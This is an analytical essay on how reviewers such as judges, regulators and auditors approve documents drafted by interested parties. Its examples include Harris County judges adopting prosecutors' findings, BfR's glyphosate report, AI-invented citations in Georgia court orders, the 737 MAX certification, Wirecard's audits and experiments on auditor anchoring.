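At least 37 of the 47 judges had once worked for the district attorney's office, which wrote the drafts. They also faced partisan elections and had no law clerks. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that overseers will do little checking under these conditions.

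The practice extends beyond one county. Steiker and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Texas Defender Service, a non-profit that works on death-penalty defence, which put the rate of complete adoption across Texas at 90%. The Death Penalty Information Center describes an Alabama case in which the court adopted an 89-page order from the state attorney general's office within one business day, leaving the word "proposed" in the title. In a case from Bexar County, Texas, the judge changed only the signature line. Single cases like these can't establish a rate, because nobody has compared the number of such orders with the number that judges in those places wrote themselves.

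### How quickly the judges signed

The dates in the files give some idea of how long judges had to check the drafts.

| Case | Findings and conclusions | Time from filing to signing |
|---|---|---|
| McGowen | 66 | Signed six days before filing |
| Matamoros | 169 | Same day |
| Johnson | 61 | Same day |
| Gates | 105 | One day |
| Rivers | 163 | Two days |
| Dennes | 158 | Two days |
| Cruz-Garcia | 192 | Eight days |
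| Burton | 47 | 26 days |

At five minutes per finding, a judge would need about 14 hours to check the 169 findings in the Matamoros case against the record, which included a four-day hearing. The 61 findings in the Johnson case would take about five hours, which a judge could fit into a day. Steiker and colleagues chose most of the examples in the table to illustrate haste, so the table is not a fair sample of all 191 sets. The two longest intervals ended in the judge's last days in office.

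The filing date is also an imperfect guide to when a judge first had the draft. In the McGowen case, the judge must have had a copy before the prosecution filed it. The researchers also found handwritten notes in the court files that suggest prosecutors were dealing with judges privately. On one draft, a prosecutor had asked a clerk, "Please do not send up to judge—I will give judge a copy". Such private dealings are a serious problem in themselves, but they also mean that some judges may have had longer to read the drafts than the official dates indicate.

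Other cases are harder to explain away. In the Thompson case, a judge signed the prosecution's findings one day after they were filed, although the case was assigned to a different judge. She later withdrew them as "signed in error", but the assigned judge had already signed an identical copy. Another judge signed 38 findings and added the note "I think I've previously signed this".

Rival drafts help only if the judge waits for both and reads them. In the Thompson case, the judge who signed by mistake did so ten days before the prisoner filed his own proposed findings. In the Freeney case, the judge signed the prosecution's supplementary findings 13 days before the deadline for both sides. Steiker and colleagues could confirm only three contested cases in which a Harris County judge adopted the prisoner's version.

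### The Medina case

Anthony Medina received a death sentence in 1996 after a drive-by shooting. He says another man fired the gun and that his lawyers barely investigated. His habeas application ran to 284 pages, with more than 70 supporting affidavits and records. The judge held no hearing and signed all 254 of the prosecution's findings.

Jack Millin, one of Medina's two trial lawyers, appears as "Mullin" or "Mullins" in both the prosecution's draft and the official ruling. According to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which Schepers and Marcus filed for Medina at the US Supreme Court in 2025, the trial transcript spells his name correctly throughout. The judge who signed the findings had not presided over the trial, so he would have needed that transcript to check them.

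The same misspelling appears in an affidavit that Medina's lead lawyer signed to defend his own work. His colleague's name is given there as "Mullin" too, although the two men had tried cases together before. Steiker and colleagues infer that the prosecutor wrote the affidavit as well as the findings. If they are right, the prosecutor drafted both the lawyer's evidence and the ruling, signed by the judge, that the evidence was credible.

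Part of that evidence conflicts with the trial record. In his affidavit, the lead lawyer says he chose not to obtain records of Medina's good behaviour in jail because such arguments rarely impress juries. But the transcript shows that the defence tried to make this argument in its closing speech and had to stop when the prosecution objected that there was no evidence for it. Schepers and Marcus add that the same lawyer had signed an earlier affidavit admitting that a different omission was not strategic. The findings never mention that earlier affidavit, but they cite his later, "credible" one at least 25 times.

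James Marcus, one of the study's three authors, represents Medina in the federal courts. The study discloses this in a footnote, and according to the petition, Medina's lawyers and their colleagues began collecting the data while his case was before a federal court. The choice of examples, and especially the account of Medina's case, is therefore best read as the work of an advocate. The counts are more reliable because they come from court files that the prosecutors also hold and could use to dispute them. However, the study's footnotes give both May 2008 and May 2009 as the date of the judge's signature in Medina's case, so the case is not reliable evidence of how quickly the judge signed.

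### Could the prisoners' claims simply have been weak?

A defender of the judges could answer that most of these applications failed because they lacked merit. Lawyers for prisoners facing execution have good reason to raise any claim that might work, and a judge who thinks a claim is hopeless may see no point in rewriting a competent draft that rejects it.

This could well explain why judges ruled against the prisoner in 185 of 191 cases, but it does much less to explain why they changed almost nothing in the prosecutors' drafts. The average set contained about 111 findings. If a careful judge would want to change only one finding in 1,000, and those findings were spread evenly, about one set in ten would still need a correction, or roughly 19 of the 185. The study reports two rulings that judges wrote themselves and one in which a judge struck out a few words. Perhaps some judges noticed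 small faults and let them pass because the result was right. But the prisoners disputed the facts in these cases, sometimes on more than a hundred points, and it is hard to believe that the prosecution was right about all of them every time.

At least one claim that a judge rejected in this way later succeeded in federal court. Martin Draughon, convicted of killing a man while fleeing a robbery, said that he had fired over the heads of the crowd. The prosecution's expert testified that the fatal bullet showed no sign of a ricochet. In his habeas application, Draughon presented another expert, who said that the bullet did show signs of one. The judge held no hearing and signed findings that Draughon's evidence was not credible, which the state appeal court accepted. A federal court then held a hearing, where evidence contradicted the signed findings, and ruled in Draughon's favour. A federal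 appeal court upheld that decision in 2005.

In Steven Butler's case, new information had no effect on the judge's conclusion. Butler claimed to be intellectually disabled, which would have barred his execution, and the judge rejected the claim largely on the word of a psychologist, George Denkowski. The state licensing board later disciplined Denkowski, who agreed to stop assessing death-row prisoners. The appeal court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider. The judge asked only the prosecution for new findings and signed them without a change. In at least 19 findings, the prosecution had simply deleted the word "credible" from references to Denkowski's affidavit. The appeal court upheld the result over the dissent of two judges. Butler's claim may still have been wrong, but the judge had a specific reason to doubt the old findings and did not take the opportunity to reconsider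 them.

The researchers selected these cases, so they cannot show how many of the other prisoners had good claims. Later defeats in federal court cannot show this either, because federal judges usually defer to the findings in dispute. Steiker and colleagues also argue that the practice lowers the quality of the claims, because lawyers who expect the judge to sign the prosecution's draft have less reason to investigate. The weaker applications then confirm the judge's low opinion of such claims. If so, many claims are weak partly because of the rubber-stamping that their weakness is supposed to excuse.

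The study also reports that judges recommended relief much more often when they had not presided over the original trial. If the claims were all hopeless, which judge heard them should have mattered little. But very few cases succeeded, and Medina's judge was also new to his case.

### The glyphosate assessment

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen. BfR, the German risk institute, disagreed. Critics asked whether BfR had written its own assessment or taken it from the manufacturers' application.

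*Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste* (Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, 2019) is a text comparison commissioned by nine members of the European Parliament from the Socialist, Green and Left groups. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden used the program WCopyfind to compare large parts of the 4,322-page assessment report with the manufacturers' application. They then read the matching passages and classed them as plagiarism where the German authority, BfR, had presented the manufacturers' text as its own. Weber is a plagiarism researcher. Burtscher-Schaden works for the Austrian environmental organisation Global 2000 and had already accused BfR in a book of copying, so he was not a neutral judge. But two outside plagiarism experts checked samples of the results, and Weber and Burtscher-Schaden published their raw data.

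| Part of the assessment | Copied from the application | Share classed as plagiarism |
|---|---|---|
| BfR on the manufacturers' own studies | 81.4% | 0% |
| BfR on published health studies | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Rest of BfR's toxicology volume | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Environment agency on published environmental studies | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The 50.1% figure drew most of the attention, and some accounts of it were wrong. It refers only to the chapters on published studies of health risks, meaning research the manufacturers had not done themselves. GUE/NGL's *Study over half of the EU safety assessment for glyphosate is plagiarism*, from the Left group in the Parliament, applied it to BfR's whole safety assessment and put the amount at about 500 pages. Agence Europe's *Pesticides, requirement for independence of authorisation procedure in EU* gave "over 50%" without naming the chapters. Those chapters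 make up about a fifth of the toxicology volume, and by Weber and Burtscher-Schaden's character counts, the plagiarised text is roughly 10% of the volume.

The total amount of copying was much larger, about 70% of the volume. Most of it came from the manufacturers' summaries of their own studies. BfR had disclosed that it was reproducing these summaries and put its own comments in italics, so the part with the most copying contained no plagiarism.

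In the chapters on published studies, readers could not tell who had written the text. The manufacturers had graded these studies on the Klimisch scale, which runs from 1 (reliable without restriction) to 3 (not reliable), with 4 for studies that cannot be graded. BfR's report contains 58 of these evaluations, each with the same grade and remarks as in the application. If BfR's staff had graded the studies independently and disagreed with the manufacturers on one in 20, the chance of all 58 grades matching would be about 5%. BfR might have left out the grades it disputed, but no published study of glyphosate was rated both relevant and reliable.

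BfR said in its introduction that its own comments would follow the grades. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden found that all 30 of these comments came from the application. BfR had also copied most of its description of how it reviewed the published studies. In eight of the comments, BfR kept the manufacturers' references to the authors, but it presented the other 22 as its own. In one of those 22, it replaced a heading that named two Monsanto scientists as the authors with "Additional comments". These changes show that somebody at BfR edited the text, but they removed information readers needed about who wrote the comments. Eberhard Greiser, an epidemiologist who advised the German parliament in 2015, accused BfR of misrepresenting the cancer studies, apparently without realising that the manufacturers had written the passages he was criticising.

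Germany's environment agency worked from the same application and copied almost nothing. It described its own method, contrasted it with the manufacturers' and gave each study its own score. It was reviewing environmental studies, which is a different task from BfR's, and it may have had more time for each one. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the procedure forced BfR to copy the manufacturers' judgments.

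### An error in the copied text, and BfR's reply

One copied passage concerned a 2009 study of cancer in mice commissioned by a manufacturer. BfR reproduced the application's statement that glyphosate had caused no relevant changes in the animals' tissue, and agreed in a comment underneath that there was no increase in malignant lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Both statements appeared in the version released for public consultation in 2014. BfR corrected its comment in March 2015. The number of mice with lymphoma had risen with the dose, from 0 in the untreated group to 1, 2 and 5, but BfR described the increase as not statistically significant. Five months later, after running its own analysis, BfR corrected that description too and admitted that it had first relied on the manufacturers' statistics.

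Weber and Burtscher-Schaden blame this on copying, but according to their own footnotes, the report's summary volume already included a discussion of the figures 0, 1, 2 and 5 in December 2013. Someone at BfR had therefore looked at the data, while the copied text elsewhere in the report still denied any increase. BfR's more important failure was accepting the manufacturers' statistical analysis, which it could have done just as easily in its own words.

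BfR has defended its work and its use of the manufacturers' text. In *Glyphosate* (2017), it says its staff examined the original studies in depth and added critical comments. According to BfR's *Glyphosate assessment*, authorities in Europe and worldwide routinely include passages from applications after a critical review, and they have no reason to rewrite a correct summary. BfR also says it deleted numerous passages that were false or scientifically unsound. When the 2019 comparison appeared, BfR stood by its conclusions and rejected "all accusations of deliberate deception", as Quartz's *A plagiarism scandal rocking the EU* reported. In its *Open letter* (2019), BfR also replied to one of the politicians who had commissioned the comparison.

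BfR is right that copying a correct summary doesn't harm the science. But its point about italic comments answers the criticism only for the manufacturers' own studies, because the comments on the published studies, which should have shown BfR's independent view, also came from the manufacturers.

The comparison could not test the claim about deletions. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden measured how much of the official report came from the application, and that figure does not show what BfR removed. Someone could list everything in the application that is missing from the report and check whether BfR had good reason to remove it. A long list of justified deletions would be evidence that BfR had checked the application.

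It is also unclear how much the copied chapters affected the final decision. BfR says that the EU based its view on cancer mainly on a later addendum, for which BfR staff went back to the original studies. That addendum contained the corrected lymphoma analysis, and BfR still concluded that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. Regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan and elsewhere reached the same conclusion. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden ask whether copying explains the disagreement with the WHO's cancer agency, and answer "a clear yes". Their comparison is good evidence that BfR took over the manufacturers' reasons for dismissing the published studies, but it cannot show that BfR would have reached a different conclusion without those reasons.

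### What copying can and cannot show

Text comparison is most useful for settling disputes about who wrote something. In 2015 Germany's agriculture ministry told parliament that the chapters on scientific literature "contained only assessments written by BfR staff". The matching passages prove this was false, regardless of whether glyphosate is safe.

A pattern across reviewers is weaker evidence about what a particular reviewer did. Schepers and Marcus concede that the record of other Harris County judges does not by itself prove that Medina's judge ignored his evidence. They compare that record to a prosecutor's office's history of excluding black jurors, which makes discrimination in a new case more likely but does not prove it. The argument about Medina therefore has to rest mainly on his own file, with its unchanged heading, misspelled name and conflict with the transcript.

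A low match is not reassuring either. In the Johnson case, the signed document was titled "The Trial Court's Findings of Fact", and only a line-by-line comparison showed that the prosecution had written all of it, including a numbering mistake. The copying would have been much harder to detect if the judge had also changed the wording, and a language model can now reword a long draft in seconds. Any rule that only forbids verbatim adoption would encourage such rewording. Matching also can't detect false statements, because an invented citation copied from the draft matches as well as a real one.

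Text comparison does indicate the miss rate when a reviewer changes nothing. Practically all the errors in the prosecutors' drafts of those 183 Harris County sets went into the official findings, so if there were any errors, the judges' miss rate was close to 100%. Independent lawyers could estimate how many errors there were by drawing findings at random from the 183 sets and checking each one against the record. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%, and the judges' trust in the prosecutors would look much more reasonable. If they found 15, the rate would be about 5%, which would mean roughly 1,000 false findings in rulings that judges had signed.

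## Case reports: errors that passed from the draft into the signed document

Case reports start from a signed document already known to be wrong, and the records show who wrote the error and who had the chance to catch it. The researchers who compared texts in Harris County, by contrast, did not know how many of the copied findings were false.

### Two invented cases in a divorce ruling

Lawyers support a statement of law by citing earlier court decisions, giving each case's name and the volume and page where it appears. Language models sometimes produce such citations for decisions that no court made. One of these citations can end up in a judge's ruling if a lawyer copies it into a proposed order that the judge signs.

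Errors appear to have passed from a draft into the signed order in the divorce of Nimat Shahid and Sufyan Esaam. He filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022 and notified her only by publication, which is allowed only after a diligent search for the other spouse. She had moved to Texas after they separated. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, saying that he had not made a proper effort to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

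Judge Watkins (2025), writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*, noted that the husband's lawyer had cited both of the order's invented cases in an earlier filing, and that the order named the same lawyer as its author. The court did not determine who, "or what", put the cases into the order, and said it could only speculate that AI was involved. When Shahid pointed out the false citations on appeal, the husband's lawyer did not address them and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed.

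The two false citations also allowed Shahid's appeal to succeed. She had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the invented cases rebutted this presumption, so the court cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. If the order had instead contained a false statement about how hard the husband had searched, the appeal judges would probably have let it stand, because they had no evidence to check it against.

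*Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says that lawyers had probably already filed hundreds of documents with invented citations in American courts, but that the Georgia case was the first its writer had seen in which a court reported that a judge's own ruling contained one.

### Payne v. State

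The Georgia Supreme Court traced a similar error in more detail the next year, and this time the drafter admitted using AI. Hannah Payne shot and killed Kenneth Herring in 2019 after following him from a minor traffic accident. A jury convicted her of murder, and the trial court sentenced her to life plus 13 years. She asked for a new trial, arguing that her lawyer should have claimed that she was making a citizen's arrest or protecting other people.

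Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft the prosecution's brief against Payne's request for a new trial and the proposed order denying it. She did not verify the AI's citations. On 12 September 2025, the trial judge signed an order denying the request. Law&Crime's *Citations to cases that don't exist* reports that Leslie's proposed order was 37 pages and the signed order 33, and that both contained the same number of citations.

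Payne appealed, and the justices heard the case on 18 March 2026. After both sides had finished, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that the signed order cited at least five cases that did not exist. At least five more citations did not support the point at issue, and three quotations were invented. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026), Leslie said she did not believe the false cases had been in her version, because "that order was revised". Peterson replied that her earlier brief had cited the nonexistent material.

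Two days later the court ordered the prosecution to explain nine citations in the signed order. Leslie then admitted using AI and listed 12 more bad citations from her filings in the trial court. Justice Land (2026), writing for the court in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, noted that one of the 12, *Bryant v. State*, was also in the signed order and appeared not to exist. The justices found that another case in the order, *Hamm v. State*, was real but did not support the point it was cited for. The signed order therefore contained at least 11 bad citations.

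On 5 May 2026 the court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required her to take 12 extra hours of training. It cancelled the trial judge's order and told the trial court to issue a new one that "shall not be prepared by counsel for either party". It also encouraged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, bearing in mind that lawyers may have used AI to write them. Some Georgia courts have since made lawyers certify their citations. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) reports that Cherokee County's is one of them.

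The instruction on drafting requires the trial court to write its own reasons. The old draft may still influence the new one, because the judge has already ruled once and knows the prosecution's arguments well.

Nobody has yet decided whether the original result was wrong. Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* (2026) quotes an affidavit in which Leslie said that the prosecution's position "did not depend solely" on the false citations and that valid precedent supported it. That may be true, but the Supreme Court did not rule on it. Payne has to wait for a new ruling, and her lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, complained in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) that the remedy for the prosecution's mistake could keep his client in prison for months or years longer.

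### Why an invented citation works like a seeded error

The invented cases in Georgia worked much like seeded errors, although nobody planted them as a test. A judge or clerk with a legal database can usually check in a minute or two whether a decision exists, without having to take a view on who should win. If an invented case is still in the order when the judge signs it, very likely nobody at the court looked it up.

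Most errors in rulings are less informative. If a judge signs a finding that a witness was honest and a higher court later disagrees, the judge may have thought hard about the witness and reached a different view.

The number of invented cases also roughly indicates how much the judge in Payne's case checked. If she had looked up a random half of the citations, her chance of missing all five of the invented cases that Peterson counted would have been about 3%. If she had looked up a quarter, it would have been about 24%. Looking up only the unfamiliar cases would have made her even more likely to find an invented one, since nobody can be familiar with a decision that does not exist. Most likely, she looked up few or none of the citations.

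The count of errors in a real order includes only those that somebody later noticed, whereas researchers who seed errors know how many they put in. In Payne's case, the count rose from nine to at least 11 once people looked again. Invented citations also test only one part of a judge's work, since a judge could study the trial evidence closely and still take the lawyer's word for the case law.

Peterson said the harm from lawyers who file false citations is "relatively minimal so long as judges read the cases", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026).

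Payne's side did not catch the errors either, although it had the strongest reason to look. Fleischman apologised to the justices and said that he sometimes does not read every case his opponent cites. This is a practical weakness in Milgrom and Roberts's argument for rival parties, which assumes that the rival knows what the drafter is hiding. Rivals do sometimes catch such errors, as Shahid's side did when it found the invented cases in her order.

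### Why editing a draft does not prove checking it

The Payne order was four pages shorter than Leslie's draft. Some of the difference could be layout, but Leslie said somebody had revised the text, and Land described the order as "largely" her work. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's report that the judge issued the order "as drafted" therefore seems slightly wrong, at least about the wording.

The many changes in *Andre v. Bendix* were good evidence that the judge had read the brief he copied. Checking is different because it requires the reviewer to open another document. A judge can cut a repetitive paragraph or soften an adjective using only the draft, but she has to search for *Bryant v. State* to discover that it does not exist.

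A reviewer who corrects a page number, restores the exact words of a quotation or removes a case that does not support the point has probably looked at the source. If the judge had made such edits in Payne's case, some citations would probably have disappeared. The matching totals suggest that she removed none, unless she replaced each one she cut.

### One invented case among several other mistakes

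*Henry County Schools v. Grant* (2026) arose from race discrimination suits by three Black former principals against a Georgia school district. The principals' lawyer drafted the trial court's order. On 10 June 2026 the Georgia Court of Appeals overturned it and held that the district was immune from some of the claims, as Elletson (2026) reported in *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*.

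*Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman) quotes an appeals court's list of errors in a trial court's order. The order cited at least one invented case, misquoted real cases, ignored binding Georgia precedent, applied federal law on motions to dismiss, and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination. The appeals court called it "troubling" that the lawyer had submitted such an order and "regrettable" that the trial court had not noticed any of the errors.

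Software that flags nonexistent cases would have caught the invented citation but missed most of the other mistakes. With the citation removed, the order would have looked more reliable but still been wrong about the law. An invented case is therefore most useful to a reviewer as a warning that the rest of the draft may contain errors, and a reviewer who only deletes the citation before signing ignores that warning.

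The case also suggests that judges can miss important errors as well as trivial ones. The appeal courts in *Shahid* and *Payne* never decided whether the trial judge had reached the right result, but the court in *Henry County* decided that the result was partly wrong. This does not prove that the judge would have ruled differently with an accurate draft, because the judge may have already favoured the principals when asking their lawyer to write the reasons.

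### The 737 MAX and the change that Boeing did not document

Omissions, unlike invented citations, aren't visible on the page. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the documents it reviewed were missing the most important information.

The FAA approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017. Two crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

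Boeing wrote the safety assessments for its aircraft, and Boeing employees also approved much of the certification work. The FAA lets a manufacturer's staff act on its behalf under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that an FAA office of 42 people oversaw 1,500 of these Boeing representatives, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. That is about 36 representatives for each FAA employee, although they did not all work on the MAX.

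The FAA also handed Boeing more of the work as the project went on. In *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*, Negroni describes the inspector general's charts, which show Boeing's share of the certification plans rising from about a third to nearly 90% in three years.

The FAA could still examine the parts it considered most important, but it relied on the manufacturer to say which changes from earlier aircraft were significant, as the inspector general explains in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant. It presented the software as a modification of a system on the previous 737, so MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA, as American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports. The safety assessment Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about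 how pilots would react.

Boeing had designed its MCAS software for extreme manoeuvres, but later in development it extended the system to lower speeds in ordinary flight and made it far more powerful. Indonesia's accident investigators reported that the original version could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time and the new one by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

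The FAA's test pilots knew about the change when they flew the aircraft in the summer of 2016, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings to various FAA staff. But the engineers responsible for certification and the officials who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they had not known, Courthouse News reported. The engineers had documents about an earlier design.

Those documents could be a fair description of the old software, so even an engineer who read them carefully would not have found the problem. The engineer would have had to ask whether the aircraft in the test programme still matched the paperwork. Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical regulator assumes the worst when a company is silent, but regulators can do this only if they expect to hear something. In a review of changes to an existing aircraft, silence about a system normally means that nothing important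 has changed.

Official inquiries disagree about how much to blame Boeing and how much to blame the certification system. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and communication contributed to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

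The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after receiving about 600,000 pages of records, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

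On either account, the established process let the company under review largely decide what its reviewer would look at. That was dangerous whether or not Boeing meant to mislead anyone, and there is evidence that some of its staff did. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

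### Wirecard and the evidence behind the figures

The accounting firm EY asked for evidence when it audited Wirecard, a German payments company, and it approved the company's accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 it refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of the company's total assets. Within days, Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

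Wirecard told its auditors that partner companies in Asia and the Middle East processed payments for it, and that much of the resulting cash was in Asian bank accounts. A trustee, an outside party that holds money for someone else, supposedly looked after these accounts. The trustee was at first a company in Singapore and later a lawyer in the Philippines.

Auditors normally verify a bank balance by writing to the bank, which replies directly so that the client never handles the answer. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not done this with the Singapore bank for 2016 to 2018, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. In 2020 the two Philippine banks named in the later paperwork said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer.

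In 2021, a special investigator for the German parliament criticised EY for missing signs of fraud in its Wirecard audits and relying on executives' assurances about important questions. In 2022, a Munich court declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator, APAS, ruled that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar businesses, and fined five individual auditors.

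EY said that it had been the victim of an elaborate fraud involving several parties, which even a thorough audit might not uncover. This defence has some merit, because a letter from a trustee comes from outside the company, and auditors would usually trust it more than the company's own ledger.

Wirecard's own arrangements had put the trustee between the auditor and the bank, so the trustee was not an independent source in any useful sense. If people working together produced a ledger, a screenshot and a trustee's letter, the fact that all three show the same €1 billion proves nothing, even though they look like three pieces of evidence. A single reply sent directly from the bank to the auditor would have been stronger evidence than everything in the file.

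### False content, omitted content and false evidence

The reviewers in these cases approved documents that could look sound to someone who read nothing else. They would have needed different checks to find the errors.

| | Georgia court orders | 737 MAX | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | False content: invented or misdescribed cases | Omitted content: a change to the flight-control software | False supporting evidence: documents for cash that did not exist |
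| Who had the correct information | Anyone with a legal database | Boeing and the FAA's test pilots | The banks |
| Check that could have exposed it | Look up each cited case | Compare the documents with the aircraft in testing | Ask the banks directly |

False content is the easiest error to check for, because the reviewer can work through the claims in the draft. A judge can check the citations one at a time and know when the job is finished. To find an omission, the reviewer has to know what a complete document should contain, or ask people who work with the thing it describes. Boeing's paperwork would have passed a line-by-line check as long as its statements were true of the original software.

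False supporting evidence can also mislead a reviewer who does check. The more carefully an auditor compares a false balance with a forged letter, the more confident the auditor becomes that the balance is correct. Steiker and colleagues suspected a milder version of this problem in the Medina case, where the prosecutor seems to have drafted both the ruling and the affidavit that supported it.

False content and omissions can also occur together. The order in *Henry County* cited an invented case and left out binding precedent. A judge who looked up every citation would have found the invented case but could still have missed the omission.

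AI drafters can produce false evidence as well as false content. Watkins recalls *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case in which lawyers submitted whole judicial opinions, with quotations, that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers stood by the opinions even after the court questioned whether they existed. A reviewer who asks the same AI system to show the source behind a doubtful claim is in a similar position to EY with the trustee's letters. The reviewer needs to get the source from somewhere the drafter does not control.

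Motives differ greatly between these cases. Somebody forged the Wirecard documents to deceive. Leslie told the court that her errors were unintentional, and the software that invented the cases had no stake in whether Payne got a new trial. Motive affects which remedies will work, but it mattered much less to the reviewer. The judge would have caught the invented cases by looking them up, whether or not Leslie had planted them deliberately.

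### How failed cases mislead

These cases became known because the approvals failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often reviewers miss errors. No one has counted the proposed orders without invented citations that Georgia judges signed in the same period, or the aircraft changes that Boeing's representatives approved correctly. Three Georgia appeals in 12 months could be due to a few careless judges or to a widespread habit of careless review.

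Case reports are also a poor guide to which errors are most common. An invented case is easy to expose years later because anyone can search for it. An omission may come to light only after an accident, and forged evidence only when the money runs out. If courts report many false citations and few omissions, this may be just because false citations are much easier to find.

Even an invented citation can go uncorrected if no one notices it in time. Shahid's side raised the problem on appeal, but Berman refers to another case in which a litigant forfeited the right to complain that a court had relied on fictional decisions. Most rulings never reach an appeal court.

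Hindsight affects these accounts too. Investigators know after a crash which of an aircraft's many systems mattered, but an FAA engineer in 2016 did not know this. Judging that engineer fairly would require knowing how many other undocumented changes the FAA's reviewers found and corrected. The same applies to Wirecard's auditors, who must have accepted many genuine confirmations over the years.

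When a warning comes before a failure, whoever gave it could not have chosen the example because of its outcome. The inspector general, for instance, had identified deficiencies in the FAA's oversight of delegated work before either 737 MAX crash.

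## Experiments with auditors: how a client's figures shape the auditor's judgment

Experiments come fairly close to repeating a real audit, such as Wirecard's, with the same documents and a different auditor, which nobody can do in practice. Researchers write a case about a fictional company, give it to practising auditors and vary only what the company's management has told them. Because each auditor receives a version at random, a clear difference between the groups' conclusions is very probably due to management's information. Many of the participants are audit seniors, who have about three or four years' experience and do much of the detailed work on an audit.

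### Seeing the client's figure first

An auditor can test a figure in the accounts with an analytical procedure, which means estimating the figure from earlier years' accounts and knowledge of the industry, then comparing the estimate with the client's figure. The auditor can accept the client's figure if the two are close, and otherwise investigates. The comparison is useful only if the estimate is independent of the client's figure, but auditors can usually see the client's unaudited figures while they are making the estimate.

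In *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments*, Kinney and Uecker (1982) found signs that audit seniors anchored on the client's recorded figure when making their own estimates. They advised auditors to consider forming their estimates without looking at that figure. They also found anchoring when seniors used a sample to judge whether a company's staff were following its controls. For that task they proposed a procedure that reduces the effect, and a professional task force used the results when it wrote the American standard on audit sampling.

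Later experiments found the same bias regardless of the trend in the accounts or how much past data the auditors had, according to the review in Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*. The auditors with biased estimates asked for extra information as often as the others, so a supervisor could not have identified them by how often they asked.

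Pike and his co-authors tested whether the bias persists after auditors investigate. They gave 59 audit seniors from a Big Four firm a case about a manufacturer that reported a gross profit of $20.0 million, up 15% on the previous year. The correct figure was about $19.0 million, but management had not adjusted its standard costs to match actual costs. All the auditors received three years of audited accounts. Thirty-one also saw the current year's unaudited figures before they estimated gross profit, and the other 28 saw them only afterwards.

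A manager in the case then asked all the auditors to investigate the increase. They received five possible explanations, two innocent and three involving an error, along with the result of one audit test for each. They ranked the tests by relevance and chose the most likely explanation.

| | Saw the client's figure before estimating | Estimated before seeing the client's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of gross profit | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
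| Average gap from the client's figure | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Ranked the most revealing test first | 19% | 57% |
| Chose an innocent explanation | 65% | About 15% |
| Identified the actual error | 13% | 54% |

The independent estimates were about $0.9 million too low on average, while those of auditors who had seen the client's figure were about $0.7 million too high. The independent estimates were therefore no more accurate, but they helped because they were further from the client's figure. A gap of $1.9 million is harder to explain by cheaper raw materials or a better mix of products.

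Auditors who had seen the client's figure first usually missed the error even when they identified the most revealing test. Six of them ranked that test first, but only two of the six found the error, compared with 14 of 16 among the auditors who had estimated first. These numbers are small, as Pike and colleagues acknowledge. Their explanation is that people who see a figure before making their own estimate mostly recall reasons it could be right, and those reasons continue to influence how they read later evidence.

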